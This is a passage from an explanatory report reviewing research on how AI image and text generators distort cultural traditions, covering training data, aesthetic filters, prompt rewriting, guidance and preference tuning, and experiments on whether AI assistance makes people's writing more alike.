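Other automatic measures calculate how similar a picture is to a text or to real photographs. Researchers check them against human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, the best measure reached a correlation of 0.31 on how well pictures matched their prompts. This is weak, but the correlation between one human rater and another was only 0.38, so the software had little room to do better. The explanations from one leading measure were less convincing. When the researchers had four language models compare them with the raters' own comments, the average score for overlap was 2.19 out of 5.

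Rege and colleagues found that the best automated measures had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's judgments of how closely a picture resembled real photographs of the item. Correlations stayed below 0.3 when people judged how likely they were to come across such an image in their country, which is closer to the cultural question. The researchers also point out that if a generator and the software that scores it were trained on the same web pictures, both may contain the same errors about what an Ethiopian pot looks like, and the score will be too high.

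In the study of historical garments, people preferred Gemini's versions of some non-Western clothes, while ChatGPT-4o sometimes did better on computed measures of similarity. A developer who relied on those measures could therefore choose the system whose clothes look worse to experts.

### Descriptions and stories

Generated text can also misdescribe a tradition. In a small test, Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria for each object. Its criteria for the saree were close to the community's, except that they allowed silk. Its criteria for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its criteria for the mridangam omitted the black disc, which most of the image generators also left out.

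*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), by Qadri and three other researchers, sorts such failures into omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension. The researchers looked for both in how language models describe places around the world and in the travel recommendations they give. Simplification is harder to detect because every sentence in a one-sided description may be true.

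For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, also from 2025, Rettberg and Wigers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. The stories contained national symbols, but their plots were much the same everywhere. The hero lives in or returns to a small town, and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. As with the recurring snow in pictures of Finland, the fault appears only when one compares stories from different countries.

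This was one small model, and the prompt specified little beyond nationality and length. A request for a named folk tale would give the model more information, so the result is better evidence of what a model does by default than of what it has learned.

### Fewer errors, and subtler ones

The overall pass rates combine generators of very different ability, so this table separates them. It shows how many pictures out of ten met every criterion in the rubrics of Johnson and colleagues.

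| Object | DALL-E 3 (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | Flux.1 dev (2024) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | GPT Image-1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Braille notetaker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pallanguzhi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Mridangam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Kasavu saree | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT Image-1 passed 29 times out of 60, while the other four generators together passed 15 times out of 240. GPT Image-1 was given a simple prompt, whereas the researchers had helped the Stable Diffusion and Flux models with longer descriptions. The 10% pass rate for the mridangam is an average of one generator that passed with five of its ten pictures and four that never passed. With only ten pictures, that generator's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

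Newer generators are not always better. Flux.1 dev never passed, while the older DALL-E 3 passed seven times. But OpenAI's 2025 model also came first in *CULTURALFRAMES*, averaging 0.85 out of 1 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.63 for Flux.1 dev. This is further evidence that OpenAI's model was an improvement, but it doesn't establish a trend across generators.

Its remaining errors were different. All ten of its mridangams had the black disc, and those that failed did so mainly because the model had added decorative patterns to the body. Its sarees had the right colour and material but sometimes didn't show the pleats and drape properly. Its failed braille notetakers had dots that didn't form valid braille. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, its errors were split about evenly between explicit and implicit expectations, while Flux.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mostly failed on explicit ones.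 As a generator gets better at following instructions, more of its remaining errors will involve things the user didn't think to mention.

These figures don't cover the leading image generators of late 2026, which may well do better. The newest model the studies identify by version came out in spring 2025, and several others were already old when the results appeared. Critics who cite the zero for the snake boat as a fact about AI in general are relying on results from systems that users have largely been able to replace.

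Subtler errors may be harder to detect. GPT-4o marked the lack of patterns on the mridangam's body as correct in 86% of pictures, while the human marker did so in only 34%. An automatic judge like this would have missed most of the mistakes the best generator still made in depicting the drum.

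## Where the distortion enters

An AI-generated picture of a mridangam can lack the drum's black disc for several reasons. The generator may have trained on too few pictures of the drum, or on good pictures captioned only "drum". A filter may have removed the best photographs from the training data. The model may not have learned the word "mridangam", or another program may have changed the request before it reached the model. Tests of finished pictures can't separate these causes, but researchers have examined most of the stages individually. Developers make the decisions at several of these stages long before anyone types a request.

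### Training pictures and their captions

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three large public collections of captioned pictures that developers use for training. They took captions about 20 ordinary subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, and had a language model work out which country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the English captions that named a place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

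Part of this imbalance comes from collecting only English captions. Among the pictures with Spanish captions in one collection, South America's share was 26.4%. Those pictures were already online, and a developer who uses only English text leaves most of them out.

More than half of the English captions (55% to 58%) named no place. For pictures of kitchens, the figure was over 80%. A model trained on thousands of such pictures learns what "a kitchen" looks like without learning that most of the kitchens may be American. This could explain why a request for "a house of worship" produced an American-looking church, although nobody knows where the pictures without a named place come from.

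Counting country names can also mislead. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that China was the most frequently mentioned country in another collection, but that only 23% of the pictures with captions mentioning it showed a person. Some of the others may show porcelain, since the search looked for country names in captions and "china" also means porcelain.

A country can also have more pictures than another but less variety among them. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the largest collection that Basu and colleagues studied, but its pictures mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Mexico's cover a wider range of subjects, including the police and migrants.

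Developers have tried to improve thin captions by using vision-language models, which generate text about pictures, to write new ones. According to *RICO* (2025), OpenAI's DALL-E 3 popularised the method. The openly published image-generator recipe *i1* (2026) uses five such captions for each picture. The new captions usually describe what is visible more fully, but they can drop the names that web captions contain.

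In *CapsFusion*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe a photograph whose original caption identified a male northern cardinal feeding a fledgling. Captioning software described it as "Two birds sitting on a tree branch." They traced the problem to the software's training examples, in which words like "person" and "city" had replaced the names of people and places. Models trained on the software's captions learned less about particular people, places and events. But these models write about pictures rather than generate them, and captioning software has improved since then.

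A newer test suggests that the improvement is incomplete. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five vision-language models describe 374 museum objects, then had an image generator draw each object from the description alone. Another model named the right culture for 55% to 59% of the drawings, compared with 52% of the original photographs. It identified the particular object in only 0.49% of the drawings, but this part of the test was very hard, since it identified only 2.67% of the photographs. The wording of the descriptions is better evidence. For the 230 objects that also had museum descriptions, 33% of the museum texts pointed to a particular object, compared with 8% to 13% of the models' texts.

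The gain in recognised culture is less certain. It was within the margin of error for three of the five models, and GPT-4.1-mini, which had the largest gain, also judged the drawings. Jiang and colleagues did not train a generator on the descriptions, but one trained on such captions would learn what is typical of a culture better than what distinguishes one work from another. A caption for Wang Mian's plum might mention the scholar-painters' tradition but omit everything that distinguishes his scroll from others in that tradition.

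### Filters for beauty

Web collections contain many bad pictures, so developers filter them. One influential filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores a picture's appeal from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit that compiles open training data, used it to select about 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection. A stricter selection, with scores of at least 6.5, contains about 625,000 pictures.

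In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Taylor, Agnew and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached a score of 6.5, all of them by Western or Japanese artists. Sixty were Japanese woodblock prints, mostly landscapes by Hokusai and Hiroshige. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian work reached that score, and neither did any Chinese painting, though the museum owns Wang Mian's painting of plum blossoms.

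Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, but the results also fit a preference for a certain kind of picture. No medieval, Greek or Roman work reached 6.5, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic landscapes, city views and portraits, so a carved bowl tends to score low wherever it was made. Such a filter would still disadvantage traditions whose main works are objects. How much it removes depends on the threshold. The median score for Islamic art was 4.56, so more than half of those images would pass at 4.5, but none would at 6.5.

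The predictor's scores reflect the tastes of a narrow group. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members had rated them. Most of the others were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder decided how to combine the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste". Developers now disclose much less about their data, so it is unclear how much this filter, or others like it, affects current generators.

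### Names the model does not know

Image generators normally produce a picture whatever the prompt, even if they have never learned the words in it. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney produces when given a word it probably never learned. They wrote 130 short prompts, including made-up names, misspellings, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. Unrelated prompts often produced nearly the same picture, such as a woman with a bird on her head instead of a hat. The researchers found ten of these recurring pictures, which they call "default images". The prompt "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

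The researchers used the same starting noise every time, which made the pictures more alike than they would be in ordinary use. They therefore also looked at 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from prompts of up to 25 characters. About 4.8% belonged to groups of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. That figure doesn't apply to longer prompts, where the words the model can depict tend to determine the picture and a word it can't depict may have no visible effect.

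An unknown word in a long prompt is therefore easier to overlook. The researchers showed 48 survey participants a picture beside a prompt that asked for a woman with a raven on her head. They had made the picture with the nonsense word "Greagoft" in place of "raven", but it looked almost as if a raven could be there. Participants rated their satisfaction with it at 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than the 4.6 they gave a picture made from another, unaltered prompt. A user who asks for a musician with a mridangam might be just as satisfied with a picture of some other drum.

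Names from other scripts are also spelled inconsistently in Latin letters. The same drum appears as "mridangam", "mrudangam" or "mridanga", so its few captions are divided among several spellings. Software also splits rare words into fragments that occur in common words, which may be why "banku" became a bank. Simonen and colleagues did not include transliterated names among their groups of prompts, so this explanation remains an inference.

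### Prompt revision

When a system doesn't recognize a name, a language model can rewrite the prompt to describe the thing in ordinary words. Commercial systems already rewrite prompts routinely, even those without unusual names. Users usually can't turn this off, and the ordinary web versions don't show them the rewritten prompt.

Urman and colleagues separated this step from the rest of the system. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday matters such as homes, work, religion and holidays, for example "a living room". They then made 31 more versions of each, every one naming a country or territory and written in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The resulting 8,960 prompts covered 15 languages. They submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the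 rewritten versions.

Some of the changes added national clichés. A request for an opposition politician in Australia gained the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. A person doing sports in Egypt became a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background, and a lawyer in Finland stood in front of snow-dusted buildings. Because the clichés were already in the instructions, an image model that followed the instructions perfectly would still draw them.

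Urman and colleagues used two scores to look for such patterns. The first, the markedness score, measures how much naming a country changes the rewritten prompt. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, giving 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Then

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewritten prompt with no country, rewritten prompt with a country)

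A living room in Cairo may well differ from one in Chicago, so a high score is not in itself a fault. The comparison between countries matters more, because a low score means that the system's version of an ordinary scene already resembles that country. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, followed closely by Middle Eastern and North African countries.

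Language may account for some of these differences. The comparison prompt was always in English, so a Finnish prompt differed from it in both country and language. GPT-Image also returned about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, and the researchers had to machine-translate them.

The second score measures flattening. The researchers listed the words that each system had added, leaving out place names, and looked for words that it added often for one context and rarely for others. The score combines two proportions:

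- **Term prevalence** is the share of the different words added for a context that are distinctive to it.
- **Term spread** is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words.

flattening = (term prevalence + term spread) ÷ 2

Suppose a system adds 1,000 different words to its prompts about a country, and 200 of them are distinctive, so prevalence is 0.20. If 252 of the 280 prompts contain at least one of the top ten, spread is 0.90, and the flattening score is (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55. A few words such as "snow" and "birch" can produce a spread this high if the system adds them to almost every prompt.

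### Why Switzerland and Finland came out worst

Swiss and Nordic contexts had the highest flattening scores. Finland, with prompts in Swedish, reached 0.55 in GPT-Image, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system and in all three languages tested. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. These results don't fit the expectation that generators treat the West fairly and flatten everyone else. Urman and colleagues' summary describes "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts" as flattened, but Switzerland and Finland are Western countries, though non-Anglophone ones.

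The ranking depends partly on how the two proportions are combined. Urman and colleagues say they chose an ordinary average to penalise lopsided scores, but an ordinary average doesn't do that. A geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, does. A prevalence of 0.20 and a spread of 0.90 have a higher ordinary average than proportions of 0.40 and 0.60 (0.55 against 0.50), but a lower geometric mean (0.42 against 0.49). The Swiss and Nordic scores are very lopsided, with prevalence of 15% to 22% and spread of 77% to 96%, so another formula might move them down the ranking. Their spread would still be striking, because at least three-quarters of the prompts for these countries gained one of the country's ten stock words, whatever the subject.

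An Anglophone default explains the results better than a division between West and non-West. American scenes come out closest to ordinary and British ones next closest, while scenes from wealthy European countries with other languages get heavy local colour. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* reached a similar conclusion from much thinner evidence. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Germany got less local colour than most countries, and English-speaking Australia got eucalyptus trees and kangaroos across many subjects.

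A country's reputation abroad may also matter. Outsiders often know Switzerland and Finland through holidays and scenery, much as the captions about Norway mostly concern mountains and views. Mexico suggests that this explanation has limits, since the pictures of Mexico are fairly varied and the systems still added sombreros and mariachi bands. A language model supplies the words, and it may have learned different clichés from those in the picture collections.

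A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. Unwanted fondue in a picture of a Swiss office is silly, and Swiss raters in *Back to the Communities* did not find stereotypes about the Swiss demeaning. Reducing modern Egypt to pyramids and pharaohs could do more harm despite a lower score if viewers know little else about the country.

### Testing the revision step alone

Image models might draw the same clichés even without the rewritten prompts, so Urman and colleagues tested two open models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described every picture. To keep language constant, they limited the test to English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

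The table shows how often some of the words appeared in descriptions of Flux-2-Dev's pictures.

| Country | Word in the description | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "union", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | "decker", as in double-decker bus | 5.5% | 16.1% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| Australia | "eucalyptus" | 0% | 5.1% |
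| India | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Revising the prompts raised markedness for all four countries with Flux-2-Dev and for three with SDXL Lightning. India was the exception, because SDXL Lightning already drew marked scenes from the original prompts. Across the two models, unrevised requests about India produced bindis, dhotis and curry, and revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Revision therefore causes some of the stereotyping, but removing it would leave any stereotypes the image model has learned. In the three commercial systems, on average, only a third to nearly half of the words most distinctive of a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

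Flattening also rose in this test, but the published scores don't match its definition as the average of two proportions. One score is 1.29, and such an average can't exceed 1. The researchers seem to have added the proportions without halving the total, so these scores can't be compared with Finland's 0.55.

None of the four countries is among the most flattened, so the researchers added a case study of Switzerland. They compared prompts translated into German, French or Italian with English prompts ending "in Switzerland" and with GPT-Image's rewrites of those English prompts. Translation alone changed generic items such as billboards and stovetops, while the rewrites added fondue and lederhosen. Lederhosen are Bavarian, and a Swiss German had noticed the same mistake in *Back to the Communities*. The case study extends the finding to one heavily flattened country, but Egypt, Mexico and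 Finland remain untested.

### Guidance

After the prompt reaches a diffusion model, guidance strengthens its effect on the picture. During training, developers leave out the caption for some of the pictures, so the model learns to estimate noise both with and without one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to combine the two estimates at each step of making a picture:

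guided estimate = *ε̂*(*c*) + *w* × [*ε̂*(*c*) − *ε̂*(∅)]

Here *ε̂*(*c*) is the estimate with the prompt *c*, *ε̂*(∅) is the estimate with no prompt, and *w* is the strength of guidance. The part in square brackets is the difference the prompt makes, which guidance exaggerates. At *w* = 0 the model uses its ordinary estimate. Some software instead uses the scale *s* = 1 + *w*, where *s* = 1 means no extra guidance. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives this form.

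Guidance favours typical pictures because it roughly multiplies each picture's probability by

(the chance that the prompt fits the picture)^*w*

Suppose that 70% of the pictures a model would make for "Chinese painting" are misty landscapes, which fit those words with a probability of 0.9. The other 30% are less obvious works, which fit with a probability of 0.3. At *w* = 1, the landscapes' share rises to 87.5%. At *w* = 3, it rises to 0.7 × 0.9³ ÷ (0.7 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.3³), or about 98%. The model can still make the less obvious works, but they are only about 2% of the pictures users see.

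Ho and Salimans found this trade-off in a model that made small pictures of everyday categories such as dog breeds. As they raised *w* from 0 to 4, a score that is higher for easily recognised pictures rose from 54 to 260. The distance between the generated pictures and real ones, on a measure that takes variety into account, was lowest at *w* = 0.1, where it was 1.55, and rose to 26 at *w* = 4. They warned that the loss of variety could do harm where parts of the data are underrepresented. Guidance has since become standard, according to *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025).

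Strong guidance also produced saturated colours, so it may be one cause of the lurid pictures of Sana'a and of the colour scheme that a Chinese painter called "too vivid", though nobody has checked either case.

When Basu and colleagues asked an early version of Stable Diffusion for photographs of ordinary things in named countries, its pictures were fairly realistic but covered almost none of the range in the training pictures. By their measure, the real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied. For example, the cars in its pictures of India looked old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed all kinds. But they didn't test different guidance settings, so it isn't clear how much guidance contributed to the loss of variety.

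### Tuning on human preferences

Developers may also tune a finished model to produce pictures that people like. Raters choose the best of two or more pictures made from the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the generator to make pictures that this model scores highly. Simonen and colleagues mention two such projects in their review. Pick-a-Pic collected more than half a million preferences, and ImageReward used 137,000 comparisons by experts. Generators tuned on ImageReward's scores produced pictures that users consistently rated higher.

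Neither fact is evidence of how such tuning affects traditions, but it could distort them when most raters don't know the tradition being depicted. Suppose that 95 out of 100 raters have never seen a mridangam, and 60% of them prefer a glossy, wrong drum to a plain, correct one. The other five know the instrument and all choose the correct drum. The wrong drum wins by 57 votes to 43. Tuning on those votes would improve the generator by the developer's measure but make it less useful to musicians. Raters who know the tradition could reverse the result, but only if developers recruited them and kept the majority from outvoting them.

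### Choices and gaps

The later stages are engineering choices. A company can show users the rewritten prompt, let them turn revision off, or tell the language model not to add national symbols that the user didn't request. It can also lower guidance, relax a beauty filter or use different raters. Each change has a drawback. For example, lower guidance makes pictures match the prompt less closely, and without revision an unfamiliar name may lead to a default image. Urman and colleagues leave open whether fixing the revision step would be enough, but their results for India suggest that it would not.

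Missing pictures and thin captions are partly a matter of choice too. Developers could collect more captions in Spanish or Tagalog and keep curators' descriptions instead of replacing them with model-written ones. Where good records exist, further training on a chosen set of works may also help. But developers are not responsible for every gap, because some museums have not put their collections online and some communities do not want their designs used.

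Changing a model's settings cannot recover knowledge that nobody recorded. Better engineering could make AI-generated images of the mridangam include its black disc, because photographs show it. But photographs capture little of what a player knows about how the disc should sound and feel under the hand.

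## Whether people who use AI produce more similar work

The tendencies in AI output affect a tradition only if people keep what the AI produces. Someone who asks for help with a story or a pattern can reject the suggestion, rewrite it, or use only part of it. Researchers have therefore tested whether works by people who used AI resemble one another more than works by people who did not. Most of these studies involve short texts by people who don't know one another, so they test for homogenisation in general rather than in any particular tradition.

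### Measuring the variety of a set

The usual measure of collective diversity is the average distance between pairs of works. For a set of *n* works,

collective diversity = (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2]

For text, the distance between two works is often 1 minus their cosine similarity, as in the markedness score for rewritten prompts.

Suppose three people retell a folk tale about a fox who cheats a farmer. One sets it during a flood, another makes it a courtroom comedy, and the third tells it as the farmer's lament. Each then revises the story with the same AI assistant, which improves the pacing and dialogue but steers all three towards the same ending, where the fox apologises at a village feast.

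| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marks out of ten | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Average mark | 5 | 7 |
| Distances between the three pairs | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Collective diversity | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Every story has improved, but the set has lost more than half its variety. None of the writers could notice that loss by looking at their own work.

Very different sets can also have the same average distance. If half the stories in a large set are copies of one tale and half are copies of another at a distance of 1, the average is about 0.5, the same as in a set where every pair differs by 0.5. The result also depends on how well the software measures distance. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, checked their measure against human judgement. Three people sorted batches of 20 answers to questions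 such as why stars might be disappearing one by one from the night sky. They put answers written by people into 7.5 groups on average, and answers from a single AI model into 1.8. Across ten batches, the number of groups correlated with the computed diversity at 0.98.

### The early experiments

The best-known experiment is *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, by Doshi and Hauser (2024). They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Compared with people working alone, writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories by people who could get one idea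 were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories written without AI. This result resembles the fox example, with smaller numbers.

In 2024, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found the same pattern in brainstorming. People using ChatGPT each had more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT users also assigned themselves less responsibility for their ideas, 48% compared with 64% in the control group.

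In an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version that its developer had tuned on human feedback. Only the tuned version made different people's essays significantly more similar. This is evidence that tuning a language model to please people narrows the range of its output, an effect that is still only suspected in image generators.

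Moon, Green and Kushlev measured how much each additional college application essay added to the ideas already in a collection. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* that the analysis covered 2,200 essays and that human essays added more than GPT-4's, even when Moon and colleagues changed the prompts and settings to make the model's essays more varied. Mikeda puts the difference at roughly two to eight times. She also says the study found that users often didn't realise their essays were converging, but it is hard to see how comparing human essays with GPT-4's own could show that.

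*Generative AI and Creativity*, a meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, which is a large average loss. Some ways of using AI may not reduce diversity, and some later experiments found no loss.

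### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, came closest to testing the effect on culture. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through a website for paid study participants, and each person had lived in only one country. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with AI suggestions, and the rest to write alone.

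Everyone completed four writing tasks in English, with at least 50 words for each. They described a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The email task was meant to reveal values, such as attitudes to authority, without mentioning culture. When someone in the AI group paused, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing one key. The researchers gave the model no information about the writer's nationality. The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas.

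Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, many of which appeared briefly as they typed. Even so, AI text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of an Indian and an American essay | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Software's accuracy in guessing the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
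| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per task, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per task, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

Essays also became more alike within each country. Similarity rose by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans, less than the 0.44 rise between the two groups.

To see which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared Indians who had used AI with Americans who had not, and Americans who had used AI with Indians who had not. In both comparisons, the two groups' writing was more similar than when neither group used AI. But AI moved Indians' writing further towards unaided American writing (0.22 standard deviations) than it moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing (0.12). Both shifts are small. They are consistent with the AI having a default style closer to American than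 to Indian English and pulling both groups' writing towards it.

The emails are the best evidence that style changed as well as subject, because they don't mention festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country. When people wrote with AI, the software guessed the country correctly 60% of the time, while always answering "India" would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays. Indians writing without AI repeated words more than Americans did, but this difference disappeared with AI, so individual Indian essays used a wider range of words even as the essays as a group became more alike.

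The researchers also compared essays on the same subject written with and without AI. One Indian writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI, described lights, sweets, new clothes and gifts, and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second essay is accurate, but much of it could also describe Christmas. A participant writing about biryani without AI explained how to cook it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and what to serve with it, while one using AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues say the biryani essays written with AI lacked regional detail, but this slightly overstates the difference, since the second writer also mentioned the Hyderabadi version.

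The evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weaker. Without AI, 54% of Indians picked an Indian public figure, compared with 44% with it. Three Indians using AI chose sushi, while none without it did. But the share who wrote about Christmas barely differed (12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it), and the groups are too small to settle the question.

The statistical tests make the similarity results look more certain than they are. A few dozen essays on each topic produce thousands of pairs, and the tests treat every pair as independent, although each essay appears in many pairs. The size of the differences is still informative.

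The abstract also says that AI gave Americans greater gains in efficiency, but the times don't support this. Indians saved 35% of their time and Americans 30%, and the difference between the savings in seconds was not statistically significant. The claim depends on a different measure, words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people write equally fast but one accepts three suggestions and the other six, the second scores half as much. Indians accepted more suggestions, so their lower score doesn't show that AI helped them less. They did edit the suggestions slightly more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%, which suggests a somewhat worse fit.

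### How the loss grows with adoption

In most experiments, either everyone in a group has AI or nobody does, but in real life some people use it and others don't. To study such mixed groups, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 4,400 short texts, half scientific hypotheses and half stories of three to five sentences. For each task, the texts came from people alone, AI alone, and people and AI working together in several ways. The researchers then mixed these texts in different proportions.

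If a share *x* of a population uses AI, two works picked at random may both come from people working alone, both come from AI users, or come from one of each. So

diversity = (1 − *x*)² × *D*(alone) + *x*² × *D*(AI) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *D*(between)

where *D*(alone) and *D*(AI) are the average distances within the two groups and *D*(between) is the average distance from a work in one to a work in the other.

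Suppose people working alone have a diversity of 1, AI users simply copy one model's answers and have a diversity of 0.33, and the distance between the groups is 1. When half the population uses AI, diversity is 0.25 + 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.83. When everyone does, it is 0.33. Diversity therefore falls by 0.17 as the first half of the population adopts AI and by 0.50 as the second half does. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues let participants decide whether to use AI, and when half of them chose to copy its answers, diversity was 0.84 of the level for people alone. A survey taken when half the people in a craft use AI could therefore badly underestimate the eventual loss of diversity.

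Under the same formula, AI can increase diversity if AI-assisted works vary among themselves and also differ from unassisted works. A mix of the two can then be more varied than either group alone. With *D*(AI) at 0.9 and *D*(between) at 1.1, diversity is about 1.03 at half adoption and falls to 0.9 at full adoption. Some of the curves that Nguyen and colleagues measured have this shape.

In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), more than 800 people saw ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, and then thought of their own. Those who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of ideas, though their individual ideas were no more creative. The AI's ideas probably added variety to a pool that otherwise contained only people's ideas, whereas in the experiment by Doshi and Hauser the AI was the only outside source of ideas.

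Another remedy is to make the AI more varied. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their single model with five and told them to answer as different characters, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington. This increased the diversity of copied answers by an amount equal to more than 40% of the diversity of people working alone. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, found something similar without having anyone use AI. They divided the diversity of a model's answers by that of people's answers to the same task, so a ratio below 1 means the model is less varied than people. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Giving the models different personalities raised the ratio in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-5.4's slogans,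 it rose from 0.18 to about 0.93.

The apparent size of the shortfall depended on how Azad and Baten defined similarity. Claude's ratio was 0.31 when they compared the meaning of the sentences that proposed new uses for objects, but 0.72 when they checked only whether two answers proposed the same basic use. A study of textiles would face the same choice, since two cloths can share a motif and differ in everything else.

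### Which part of the work people do

Diversity fell most when people copied a finished answer. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, when the AI supplied only ideas and people did the writing, their hypotheses were more diverse as a set than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less diverse. This seems to conflict with Doshi and Hauser, whose participants also received only ideas. One likely reason for the difference is the length of the ideas. Doshi and Hauser's were about three sentences long, enough to fix the plot of an eight-sentence story. Nguyen and colleagues' model offered several phrases of three to five words, and participants could ask for more, but each phrase left most of the decisions to the writer.

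In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the human role more systematically. They passed each story along a chain in which one contributor planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains were all human, some used only GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and in the rest people did only one kind of job. In all, 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but the all-human stories were far more diverse (0.53 against 0.19).

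One human role recovered some of the lost diversity, depending on which role it was:

| The person's job in an otherwise AI-run chain | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

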